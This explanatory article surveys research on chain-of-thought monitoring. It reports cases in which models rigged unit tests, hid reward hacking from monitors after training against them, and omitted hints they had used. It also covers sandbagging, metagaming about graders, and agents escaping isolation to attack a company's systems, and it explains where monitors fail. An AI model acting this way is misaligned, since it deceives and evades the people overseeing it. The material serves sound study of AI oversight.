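# What chain-of-thought monitoring reveals that output monitoring misses, and what happens when the reasoning is trained against

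## Reasoning, outputs and what a monitor can learn from each

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the text an AI model writes while it works on a problem, before it answers or acts, to detect misconduct. This text is called the model's chain of thought (CoT) or reasoning trace, and a model trained to write one is called a reasoning model. Output monitoring instead judges a model by its final answer, the code it writes and the commands it runs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, calls CoT monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Reading the reasoning can expose evidence in the output that nobody had noticed, as well as facts about the model for which the output contains no evidence.

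### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using one pass through the network, a fixed amount of computation, for each token. Hard problems can need more steps than one pass allows. Writing intermediate text lets the model spread those steps over many passes, because each new token can build on the ones before it. Users of earlier chat models got this effect by adding "think step by step" to the prompt.

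Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to produce a chain of thought. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes text like that of the high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, such as whether a program passes its tests, but training affects everything the model writes on the way to that answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this process as a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. It also describes the chain of thought as a private space where the model isn't penalized for what it writes. A chat model's step-by-step text, by contrast, is part of its answer and has to meet the same standards of helpfulness and harmlessness. The absence of a penalty on the chain of thought is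 the main reason to expect reasoning to contain things that outputs leave out. That expectation rests on OpenAI's account of its own training, and it weakens once the reasoning text is itself rewarded or penalized, directly or indirectly.

Reward hacking means obtaining the reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured instead of doing the intended task. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) deliberately builds several small examples. In one, a model writes a Python program and sees two of the tests that the program must pass. The reward depends only on those two, and the researchers hold back a third. A program that returns the right values for the two visible inputs and nonsense for all others therefore earns full reward. In another, the checker of a mathematics problem accepts the correct answer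 or any negative number. In a third, the model translates mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the reward depends only on whether the result compiles, so the trivial statement "true" is rewarded too.

### Kinds of monitor

A monitor is usually another language model, but it can be a person. An answer-only monitor reads the prompt and the model's textual answer. An action-only monitor reads the prompt and the model's tool calls, which are instructions to outside software, such as to run a command, edit a file or send a message. Tool calls count as outputs here, even when the model goes on reasoning afterwards, because they are actions with their own effects. Answer-only and action-only monitors are both called "output-only". A CoT monitor reads the chain of thought, usually together with the outputs.

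Definitions of a CoT monitor differ on whether it also sees the output. The one that Anwar and colleagues define gets the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a policy report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks developers to publish separate results for action-only, CoT-only and full-context monitors (which read everything). If a CoT-only monitor beats an action-only one, the reasoning was better evidence than the actions, but the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning adds for someone who already has the actions.

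### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a property of interest from the chain of thought. OpenAI calls it two-sided because it depends on both what the model writes and which monitor reads it. A better monitor can therefore raise monitorability without any change to the model. Faithfulness is how well the chain of thought reflects the factors that actually produced the output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes both from thought-response consistency, which is absent when a model plans a safe response in its reasoning and then produces a harmful one.

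Suppose a model decides to hard-code the test answers without needing to reason about it, then writes a justification in its chain of thought that mentions the hard-coding. The justification is unfaithful because it played no part in producing the code, but a monitor can still read it and flag the code. Now suppose a model examines a C program for security flaws and writes down every step its verdict depends on, including a mistaken one. This chain of thought is faithful, but a monitor that cannot tell a sound security argument from a merely plausible one will not find the mistake.

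Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for both combinations in real models and came close to finding each. In their security study, DeepSeek-14B analysed code for vulnerabilities. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations (its internal numerical state) that tracked whether the text identified a vulnerability, then removed the component of the activations along it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they used random directions (p = 0.051). The result is suggestive causal evidence that the written step has a counterpart inside the model, but it falls well short of proving that the whole trace is faithful.

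A jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. It matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case the jury unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's claim that embedded null characters would make a program underestimate the length of a string and so overflow a buffer. The claim is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. Two human annotators with the same materials agreed with each other moderately well, and much better than the jury agreed with either, so the jury's poor results were largely due to the jury rather than the materials.

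Their other study had the opposite result. Factual questions carried a note saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option, and the monitor had to identify which answers the note had swayed. Given the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, it classified all 22 cases correctly. Seven attempts to locate where the note acts inside the model found nothing stable. Most of the reasoning traces (73%) mention the note, but whether those mentions reflect how the note influenced the answers remains unverified. The monitor also did not need the reasoning to get a perfect score, because the swayed cases gave the expert's option and the others gave the correct one, so a rule that looks only at the final answer also gets 22 out of 22.

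Most monitoring does not need the chain of thought to be completely faithful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made this point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It proposed treating the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for work that takes memory or planning than as a narrative of the model's thinking, and asking whether the scratchpad contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

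### What the reasoning adds to the output

Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property the monitor should detect. The conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X,O) measures how much, on average, seeing Z reduces uncertainty about Y for a reader who already has X and O. It is never negative, and it is zero when Z adds no information about Y beyond what X and O provide.

Anwar and colleagues, who put monitoring in these terms, assume that the prompt X produces the reasoning Z, that X and Z together produce the output O, and that Y depends only on X and O. Under this assumption I(Y;Z|X,O) = 0, which one of their proofs relies on. Their standard example of Y is whether a piece of code bypasses its unit tests. This is a fact about the code, so a perfect reader of the code could learn nothing further about it from the reasoning.

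Their main theorem compares an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning with one that sees only the prompt. They define uplift as the first monitor's accuracy minus the second's, and show that it lies between 0 and √(2·I(Y;Z|X)), with information measured in nats. Positive uplift therefore means that the reasoning is better than no evidence about the run. In practice, it matters more how much the reasoning adds to the output. If both monitors also see the output O, the same proof shows that the gain is at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X,O)), which is zero under their assumption.

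They also prove that an ideal reader of outputs does at least as well as an ideal reader of reasoning alone, because someone who has only the reasoning must average over all the outputs that could follow from it. For example, a chain of thought may perfectly describe a correct recursive algorithm, but whether the program overflows its memory stack depends on a choice the model makes later, such as passing a large matrix by value.

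Reading the reasoning still helps people catch rigged code, because real monitors are far from ideal. A long program may bury its special treatment of the visible tests in a helper function, while the reasoning may include one line stating that only those tests need to pass. Anwar and colleagues use the notion of usable information, which is what a reader of limited power can extract, as opposed to what is there in principle. Writing out an intermediate step can increase usable information without increasing the information present in principle. For example, the product of two large primes determines its factors, but a reader who can't feasibly factor it learns something from seeing them written down.

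Whether the reasoning adds information depends on the choice of Y. If Y is a belief (such as the model's view that it is probably being tested), a motive, or how the model would behave on other inputs, two runs can share a prompt and an output but differ in Y. The reasoning Z can then carry information about Y that the prompt X and output O don't, so I(Y;Z|X,O) can be positive. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of dangerous capabilities, is a clear case. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a sandbagging model's false answers are not dangerous in themselves, and that the worry is why the model gave them.

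In an invented example, half of the wrong answers to a question come from ignorance and half from sandbagging, and the answers are identical. A monitor that sees only the answer can identify the cause no more than 50% of the time, however skilled it is. The plan to sandbag appears in the reasoning in 80% of the sandbagged runs and never in the others. A monitor that also reads the reasoning, and assumes ignorance wherever no plan appears, is right 90% of the time. The reasoning removes about 0.61 bits of the one bit of uncertainty that the answer left. If the reasoning never mentioned the plan and looked the same in both kinds of run, the gain would be zero.

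The information-theoretic results do not carry over directly to properties of the computation or of the model itself, such as situational awareness. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their causal model applies to these properties, and one theorem fails for them. When the output determines Y, reasoning that predicts nothing about the output cannot help a monitor, so I(O;Z|X) > 0 is a necessary condition. But a model may write that its situation looks like a test and then give the answer it would have given anyway, in which case the reasoning reveals the belief without predicting anything about the output.

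Output monitoring can therefore miss evidence in two ways. The evidence may be in the output but overlooked, in which case a stronger monitor, a longer inspection or other tests might have found it. Or the evidence may be absent from the output, in which case no monitor can recover it from that output alone. Other outputs may still provide it. A researcher can establish that the expert's note sways the model by comparing its answers with and without the note, without reading any reasoning. Anyone who thinks to try other inputs can likewise observe how the model behaves on them.

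OpenAI's evaluations include three kinds of test. Outcome-property tests concern something measurable in the output, such as reward hacking. Process tests concern the steps the model took, such as which theorem it applied, which a written proof may show but a bare number will not. Intervention tests change one thing in the model's environment and check whether a monitor can detect why the behaviour changed. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), who released many of the datasets behind these tests, hope that CoT monitoring will also help people understand a model's goals, values and reasons for acting. Claims about these are harder to check than code, because transcripts don't come labelled with the model's motive. Interventions only partly solve this problem because, as Bürger and colleagues note, they can establish how often something influenced the model across many runs, but not whether it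 did so in a particular run.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 20 of an AI agent's 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct. One monitor reads only the outputs and catches 12 of the 20 (60%). Another also reads the reasoning and catches 18 (90%). Each wrongly flags 1% of the other 980 transcripts, or about 10. A person who checks every flag therefore reads about 22 transcripts with the first monitor and 28 with the second, while the number of bad transcripts missed falls from eight to two.

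Equal false-alarm rates make the comparison fair, since any monitor can catch more by flagging more. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) fixes the rate in the same way. Its monitor gives each transcript a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers set the threshold so that it flags 5% of the runs in which the agent did only its assigned task. In the example, a 5% rate would produce 49 false alarms in the search for 20 real cases.

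Accuracy would barely show the difference between the two monitors. The one that reads outputs classifies 982 transcripts correctly and the one that reads reasoning 988, while a monitor that never flags anything gets 980 right. OpenAI's suite uses g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases caught by the share of innocent cases passed. The output monitor scores 0.59 on this measure and the reasoning monitor 0.89.

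The six additional catches do not by themselves show why the output reader missed them. Perhaps in four the trick was hidden in a helper file, and the other two were sandbagged answers identical to honest mistakes. A better output reader could catch the first four, but it could flag the other two only by also flagging the honest mistakes.

### What monitoring needs

Davies and Bearman describe CoT monitoring as depending on a chain of five conditions, and propose an indicator that developers could publish for each. They do not claim that the list is exhaustive, but in every failure they found in the literature, at least one of the conditions was not met.

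| Condition | What can break it | Proposed indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists and complex tasks need it | Architectures that reason in internal states instead of text | Access for qualified outsiders to raw reasoning and to details of the architecture |
| It is in readable human language | Drift into compressed or private language | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful | Justification after the fact; text that only supports hidden computation; encoded content | A suite of tests covering each failure |
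| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | A weak monitor, collusion with the monitored model, evasion | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past |
| The reasoning adds to what the actions show | A shrinking gap between monitors with and without it | Results for action-only, CoT-only and full-context monitors |

Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of the "need" in the first row, using medical diagnosis as their example. At Level 0, the model could have reached the diagnosis without writing anything. At Level 1, it needs the written reasoning, perhaps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but it can still account for the patient's age afterwards in a single unwritten step. At Level 2, the influence of age cannot be separated from the written computation, and at Level 3, the model must devote a run of consecutive steps mainly to age. They found monitoring failures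 at the three lower levels, and conjecture that the reasoning becomes monitorable at Level 3 if the run is long enough. A developer who shows that a task requires reasoning has not yet shown that the property of interest must affect the answer through that reasoning.

Readability is the easiest condition to check, but meeting it guarantees little about the others. After Anwar and colleagues trained a model on the Python task with the flawed reward alone, its reasoning scored 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but only 0.8 out of 4 for coverage, which measures how completely the reasoning explains the answer. A reader could follow the text easily but learn little about how the model arrived at its program.

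Reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways, so testing faithfulness takes several methods. To detect justification after the fact, a researcher can plant a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Altering or cutting the reasoning shows whether the model's performance depends on it. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning tests for content hidden in the exact wording, because losing that content should lower performance. Monitoring doesn't always require faithful reasoning, though. If the evidence is in the output but hard to find, an unfaithful trace that points to the right line of code is good enough. If the monitor is meant to identify a motive, the trace is often the only evidence available, and it has to be right about that motive even if it is wrong about other things.

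A monitor can fail in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap and elicitation error. An information gap means that the monitor cannot work out from the reasoning what the model is going to do, as with encoded text. Elicitation error means that the monitor would misjudge the property it is checking for even if it could see the output. The jury that accepted the null-character argument had the code, the answer and the reference answer, so its failure was an elicitation error, and more legible reasoning would probably not have prevented it.

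The study of expert notes does not meet the last condition, even though all 22 of its verdicts were correct. This condition is also worth tracking over time, now that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported signs that their newer models are harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman observe that the gap between monitors with and without access to the reasoning can shrink either because the reasoning has become too poor to help or because methods that rely on actions have improved. For properties that can be determined from the output, either explanation may be true, and an improvement in action-based methods is good news. For a belief or motive that leaves no trace in the output, better analysis of actions cannot close the gap, so a smaller gap means that the reasoning reveals less or that the monitor interprets it less well.

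## Misbehaviour that reasoning makes easier to detect

A monitor that reads an agent's code and commands can miss misconduct that is plainly visible in them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues in March 2025, is the founding study of how much the reasoning helps in such cases. It came out of a training run at OpenAI and reported how well another language model could detect misbehaviour by the company's then most advanced reasoning model while that model was still in training.

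### Rigged tests in a training run

In each task, the model had to add functionality to a code repository so that all the unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves correctly) would pass. It alternated between writing reasoning, opening files and editing them. During training it found two ways to earn the reward without adding the functionality. It could call exit(0), which exploited a bug in the environment to end the run before all the tests had executed. It could also raise SkipTest, an exception that makes the testing framework skip a test, from code outside that framework. Training reinforced both tricks, and they spread to nearly every environment before the researchers fixed the bugs.

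The monitor was GPT-4o, a chat model much weaker at programming than the model it monitored. The researchers prompted it to check whether that model had edited the tests, skipped them or hard-coded results to pass them. GPT-4o read the whole record, including the reasoning, in one set-up and only the tool calls and final outputs in the other. The researchers also tried a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on the whole record. In the table, recall is the share of hacked runs that the monitor flagged, and precision is the share of flagged runs that contained one of the two hacks.

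| Monitor | Recall, exit(0) | Recall, SkipTest | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

These figures mean that, for every 100 hacked runs, GPT-4o caught 60 from the actions and raised about 14 other flags. With the reasoning, it caught 95 and raised about 28 other flags, so the comparison doesn't hold the false-alarm rate fixed. Some of the other flags were probably correct, though, because the prompt asked about any kind of test-rigging and the scoring counted only the two known hacks.

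The researchers identified the runs that contained a hack by searching the code for strings typical of the hacks. They could write that search only after they knew about the hacks, but it uses nothing except the agent's output, and it finds every case that the scoring counts. The 40% of hacks that GPT-4o missed when it read only the actions were therefore all present in the text it read. The reasoning added an explanation. In one exit(0) run, the model wrote that the full solution would be hard, that exiting would let the tests end gracefully, and that this was "unnatural but tests might pass". Many legitimate programs also call exit, which may be why GPT-4o detected so few of these runs from the actions alone.

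The 95% recall was measured on two hacks that were simple and widespread enough for people to find. Nobody knows how many hacks both the monitor and the researchers missed. Baker and colleagues say they had found few unflagged hacks in programming tasks, but had not yet studied this systematically.

The same general prompt also caught tricks that worked on only one problem, for which no one had written a text search. In one run, the model decompiled a copy of the reference solution left in the environment by mistake, and copied the code. In another, its program read the test file to extract the value it was supposed to compute. In a third, it replaced the data library pandas with a local imitation and gutted 19 other files until the tests passed. Catching these tricks during training let the researchers repair the environments. They noticed the exit(0) trick at about the same time as the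 monitor flagged it, and the SkipTest trick only after the monitor had flagged it.

In both of the GPT-4o failures that the researchers published, the model mentioned the hack in its written report but still cleared the agent. It accepted one exit(0) run in which the agent had also implemented some of the requested functionality, and it excused one use of SkipTest on the grounds that the skipped features were optional. The researchers expect that a stricter prompt, or a majority vote over several readings, would fix many such errors. GPT-4o-mini often failed to return any verdict, so its 12% partly reflects trouble following a long prompt. On this evidence, a weaker model can oversee a stronger one, but there is a limit to how weak it can be.

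In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI expected the advantage of reading the reasoning to grow as agents produce longer and more complex work. It gives the example of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code, which is very hard to find by reading the code but easy to suspect if the agent has written "Let's hack". That prediction depends on agents continuing to write down their intentions, and Baker and colleagues found that an agent trained against the monitor learned to hack without doing so.

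### A wider range of tasks

OpenAI built its December 2025 suite, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, to test whether the advantage holds for other kinds of conduct, which one training run on programming cannot show. The suite contains the intervention, process and outcome-property tests introduced above. It scores monitors with g-mean², which gives zero to a monitor that flags everything or nothing. Some tasks involve no misconduct, while others test for sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user), bias, or cheating and lying.

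In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. This overall result combines two advantages. In outcome-property tests, the reasoning makes evidence in the output easier to see, while in process and intervention tests, it may provide evidence that the output lacks. The weakest result came from Scruples, a sycophancy evaluation, where monitorability was very low even when monitors could read the reasoning.

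Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. To separate this effect from that of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and be easier to monitor. A plausible reason is that a larger network does more computation per token, so less of it has to appear as text. Running the small model for longer uses more compute and may also mean slightly lower capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model size only once and the medium-sized model was well off the trend.

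OpenAI also found that letting a monitor of its o4-mini model reason for longer improved the monitor's predictions, and that they improved faster if it could see the chain of thought than if it could see only actions and answers. In another test, OpenAI asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. Reading the model's new reasoning improved monitoring more than reading only its new answers did, so the reasoning revealed more even when the question was about the model's own conduct. OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few forms of question.

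Reinforcement learning could have made reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour, because it rewards whatever text leads to a good score. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitorability rose early in two of its large training runs and then changed little. It warned that it had followed only two runs and that much larger ones might behave differently. By September 2026, its system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by Davies and Bearman, described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and a much larger set of tasks that the model can complete without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible and informative. These reports don't show that reinforcement learning caused the decline, but the December 2025 result can't be assumed to hold for these models.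 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now all publish some comparison of monitors with and without access to the reasoning, but their tasks and metrics differ too much for readers to compare models across companies.

### Answers that leave out the hint

A model's reasoning can mention an influence that its answer to the user omits. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how often this happens in 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose reasoning anyone can read in full. He took 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard exam collections and added a misleading hint to each. He used six kinds of hint, including one that cited a professor's opinion and one that cited an answer key obtained through unauthorized access. Of about 35,000 responses, he kept the 10,506 in which the model chose the wrong option the hint pointed to. He then searched the reasoning and the answer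 separately for keywords related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) | 9,222 |
| Reasoning omits it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) | 1,284 |
| Total | 3,450 | 7,056 | 10,506 |

All four percentages are shares of the 10,506 influenced cases. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Among the 9,222 cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out in 63.1%. Young's discussion at one point gives this last share as 55.4%, which the counts don't support. The totals are the most useful figures for choosing what to monitor. Across all influenced cases, the answer mentions the hint in about a third and the reasoning mentions it in 88%.

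The models differed greatly in how often they mentioned the hint only in their reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6% of its influenced cases, and Step-3.5-Flash in 94.7%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 influenced answers contained a keyword. The kind of hint also mattered. Models that followed the professor mentioned the authority in both their reasoning and their answer 58.8% of the time, whereas models that used the leaked key mentioned it only in their reasoning 62.7% of the time.

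An answer can omit the hint without concealing it. Young examined more than 60 cases by hand and found that the answer was most often a single letter with no explanation, so it left out the hint along with everything else. A smaller number were more troubling. In one, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave a medical reason for an option other than the hinted one, but its answer defended the hinted option with an account of dilute urine and mineral deposits that had not appeared in the reasoning. Someone reading only that answer would wrongly think the model had argued for the option independently of the hint.

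The counts could be too high or too low. A keyword search misses paraphrases. It also accepts irrelevant matches, because Young's list includes ordinary words such as "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which have many chances to appear in a trace of several thousand tokens. A model may also mention a hint without relying on it. Young counts a case as influenced if the model picked the hinted wrong option, but some models would have made the same mistake without the hint. About 6.5% of the responses hit a length limit, which may have cut off answers and raised the 55.4% by up to three percentage points.

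A monitor with the prompt and the correct answer could suspect most of these cases without seeing the model's reasoning, as with the expert notes in the study by Li and colleagues. In ordinary use, the monitor often has no correct answer, and the reasoning takes its place in showing which replies deserve a second look.

### Checking the answer instead of the argument

Giving a monitor the reasoning does not ensure that it examines the reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how far monitors rely on the conclusion instead. They collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from three frontier models, which were told to number their steps. Physicists and language models helped label the first false step in each flawed solution. There were 130 sound solutions, 83 with an error and a wrong answer, and 24 with an error but the right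 answer. The errors were ordinary mistakes in work written for a reader, so the study tests how monitors judge arguments and doesn't measure how well they catch deliberate deception.

Yeadon and colleagues then had eight language models look for errors and scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The models averaged 0.637 without the reference answer and 0.796 with it. But simply flagging every solution with a wrong final answer, without checking its steps, scores 0.888 on the same set.

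Part of the improvement came from sound solutions, where the reference answer raised the share that monitors passed from 66% to 76%. The rest came from flawed solutions with wrong answers, where the share that monitors flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell by 8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3, so there is no sign that the reference answer helped. This matters for reward hacking, because a successful hack also produces a result that passes the check. However, the evidence from those 24 solutions is thin, because the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them. In the others, the model later repaired the error, made it in a side remark, or reached a conclusion that did not depend on it.

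A second experiment gives firmer evidence because it changed the reference answer and left the reasoning alone. Seven of the monitors received 82 flawed solutions, each with its own wrong answer presented as the certified correct one. They flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no reference answer. In 177 instances, a monitor had earlier identified the exact faulty step without help. Monitors then passed the solution in two of these instances when they saw the true answer, and in 98 when they saw the false one. More accurate monitors were no better at resisting the false answer. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate of the eight without a reference answer, flagged 83% of the flawed solutions in that condition and 19% when given the false answer.

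Conversely, when the researchers attached a false reference answer to 50 sound solutions, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitor blamed a particular step in the middle of the argument, even though that step was correct. Monitors are right to give weight to a reliable answer key, but a test that supplies one measures both how well they check the reasoning and how well they compare the conclusion with the key. Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing monitors without the key, and reporting separately on cases where the conclusion reveals the error and cases where it doesn't.

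*CoT Red-Handed* found that reading the chain of thought helped monitors spot subtle sabotage, but that plausible justifications in it misled them and made them worse at spotting obvious sabotage.

### A monitor that was not running

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their reasoning was often explicit, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent as writing "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

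OpenAI claims that its current CoT monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Davies and Bearman write more cautiously that the system "would likely" have caught it. The claim is about how the system in use in late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, would have performed if it had been running at the time. For its retrospective review, OpenAI improved its monitors' recall on the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the system in the claim had the same improvements. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the agents' conduct independently, but according to Redwood Research they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their work.

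In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which draws on what was public in early August, Küsters raises the more general objection that misconduct a monitor can detect in one transcript may still raise no useful alarm among millions. Even a low false-alarm rate can bury the real cases at that volume, and alarms must also reach someone who will act on them. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team had noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet in late May, but those leading the response to a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance. The company has since connected its CoT monitors to alerts that page its staff. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

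The agents' actions also contained evidence of the misbehaviour. Unusual use of credentials triggered the alert that started OpenAI's investigation on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI later ran its auto-review system, one of the controls used in its products, on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The claim about CoT monitoring compares having a monitor that reads everything with having no such monitor. To credit the day's warning to the reasoning, OpenAI would have to run the same monitor on the same transcripts with the reasoning removed.

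## Beliefs about being tested or simulated

A model that refuses a request for bomb-making instructions may believe the request is real or suspect a test of its safety training, and the refusal can read the same either way. Similarly, a model that blackmails a fictional executive may believe the story in its prompt or treat it as a puzzle whose solution is blackmail. The output alone cannot show which belief the model held, just as it cannot show whether a wrong answer is sandbagging or an honest mistake.

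Developers test models to predict how they will behave in deployment, but the same behavior in a test supports different predictions depending on whether the model believed it was being tested or simulated.

| What the model believes | What a refusal suggests | What a harmful act suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | It would probably refuse in deployment too | It would probably do the same in deployment |
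| This is a safety test | It might comply where nothing looks like a test | It misjudged what the test rewards, or the belief hardly affected its choice |
| This is a puzzle without consequences | Refusing may have looked like the solution | It might behave better with real stakes, unless the real situation also resembles a puzzle |

In a hypothetical test, a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, but it refuses 30 of those only because it suspects it is being tested. If nothing in deployment raises that suspicion, it will refuse only 60 of the same requests. Its test outputs would look the same if none of the refusals depended on suspicion.

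The belief also affects how a developer should respond to a failure. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, point out that a model that misses the harm in a request needs different safeguards from one that recognizes the harm and goes ahead.

### Tests, simulations and graders

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It is verbalized if the model says so, usually in its chain of thought. A simulation belief is a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated and its actions have no real effects. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model can recognize that it is being tested without believing its surroundings are simulated, because tests can involve real systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an evaluation, but the systems they attacked were real.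 A model may also take its prompt for interactive fiction that nobody is grading.

We can't tell from either belief what the model will do next. Behaving differently because the situation looks like a test is evaluation gaming, which needs separate evidence. Nadeau draws a similar distinction in *AI pulls back the curtain*. He uses "simulation observation" for a model's spontaneous remark that its input is artificial, and finds no firm rule about what models do afterward.

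*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes a broader idea. A model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story, whether or not it decides that it is in training, a test or deployment. In one of the paper's examples, the instructions forbid the model to use code for its calculations. The model considers using code anyway, then decides against it because someone inspecting the conversation would see the tool call. An output monitor would record only that the model obeyed. The reasoning suggests that it obeyed because it expected to be caught if it didn't, which would be worrying in any setting.

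A metagaming model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. It may correctly recognize an alignment test but still conclude that the test rewards following a dangerous instruction. Checking only whether the model recognized the test would miss this error.

### The rise during an OpenAI training run

In a 2025 paper on reducing scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied a stretch of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's model o3. This stretch trained capabilities and came before any safety or alignment training. During it, the share of samples in which the model voiced awareness of an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%.

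That figure counts only remarks the model wrote during alignment evaluations. On capability evaluations, such remarks stayed at zero throughout. The run contained no alignment environments, so the model did not learn the habit from such tests. It also did not become significantly better at telling real transcripts from test transcripts when asked afterwards. Training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to mention testing, with little change in its ability to recognize a test. The count also leaves out any suspicions the model did not write down. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, asks in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* how far anyone can trust the other 80% of results.

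Metagaming in the broader sense, as judged by a CoT monitor, rose on both alignment and capability evaluations. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a test that tempts an agent to falsify logged readings, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Incentives mattered more. One test is a quiz with two versions, and the instructions in both tell the model that it is being evaluated. In the first version, they say that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. In the second, they say that a score below the threshold will block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. Since both versions announce the evaluation, this increase cannot mean that the model became better at spotting one.

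The model's vocabulary made its reasoning harder to monitor. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the scenario, and the researchers found these uses only through extensive manual review. It also used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for many things to do with deception or evaluation, and wrote that name more often than "OpenAI". A keyword search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed much of this. However, Hobbhahn says the model also quite regularly searched its own files for the script that would grade it, and an action-only monitor could have detected that metagaming.

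The model did not behave better as it reasoned more about oversight. In one test, it answers a survey privately and then gives a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The model's reasoning about oversight increased during the run, while its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended near its high starting level.

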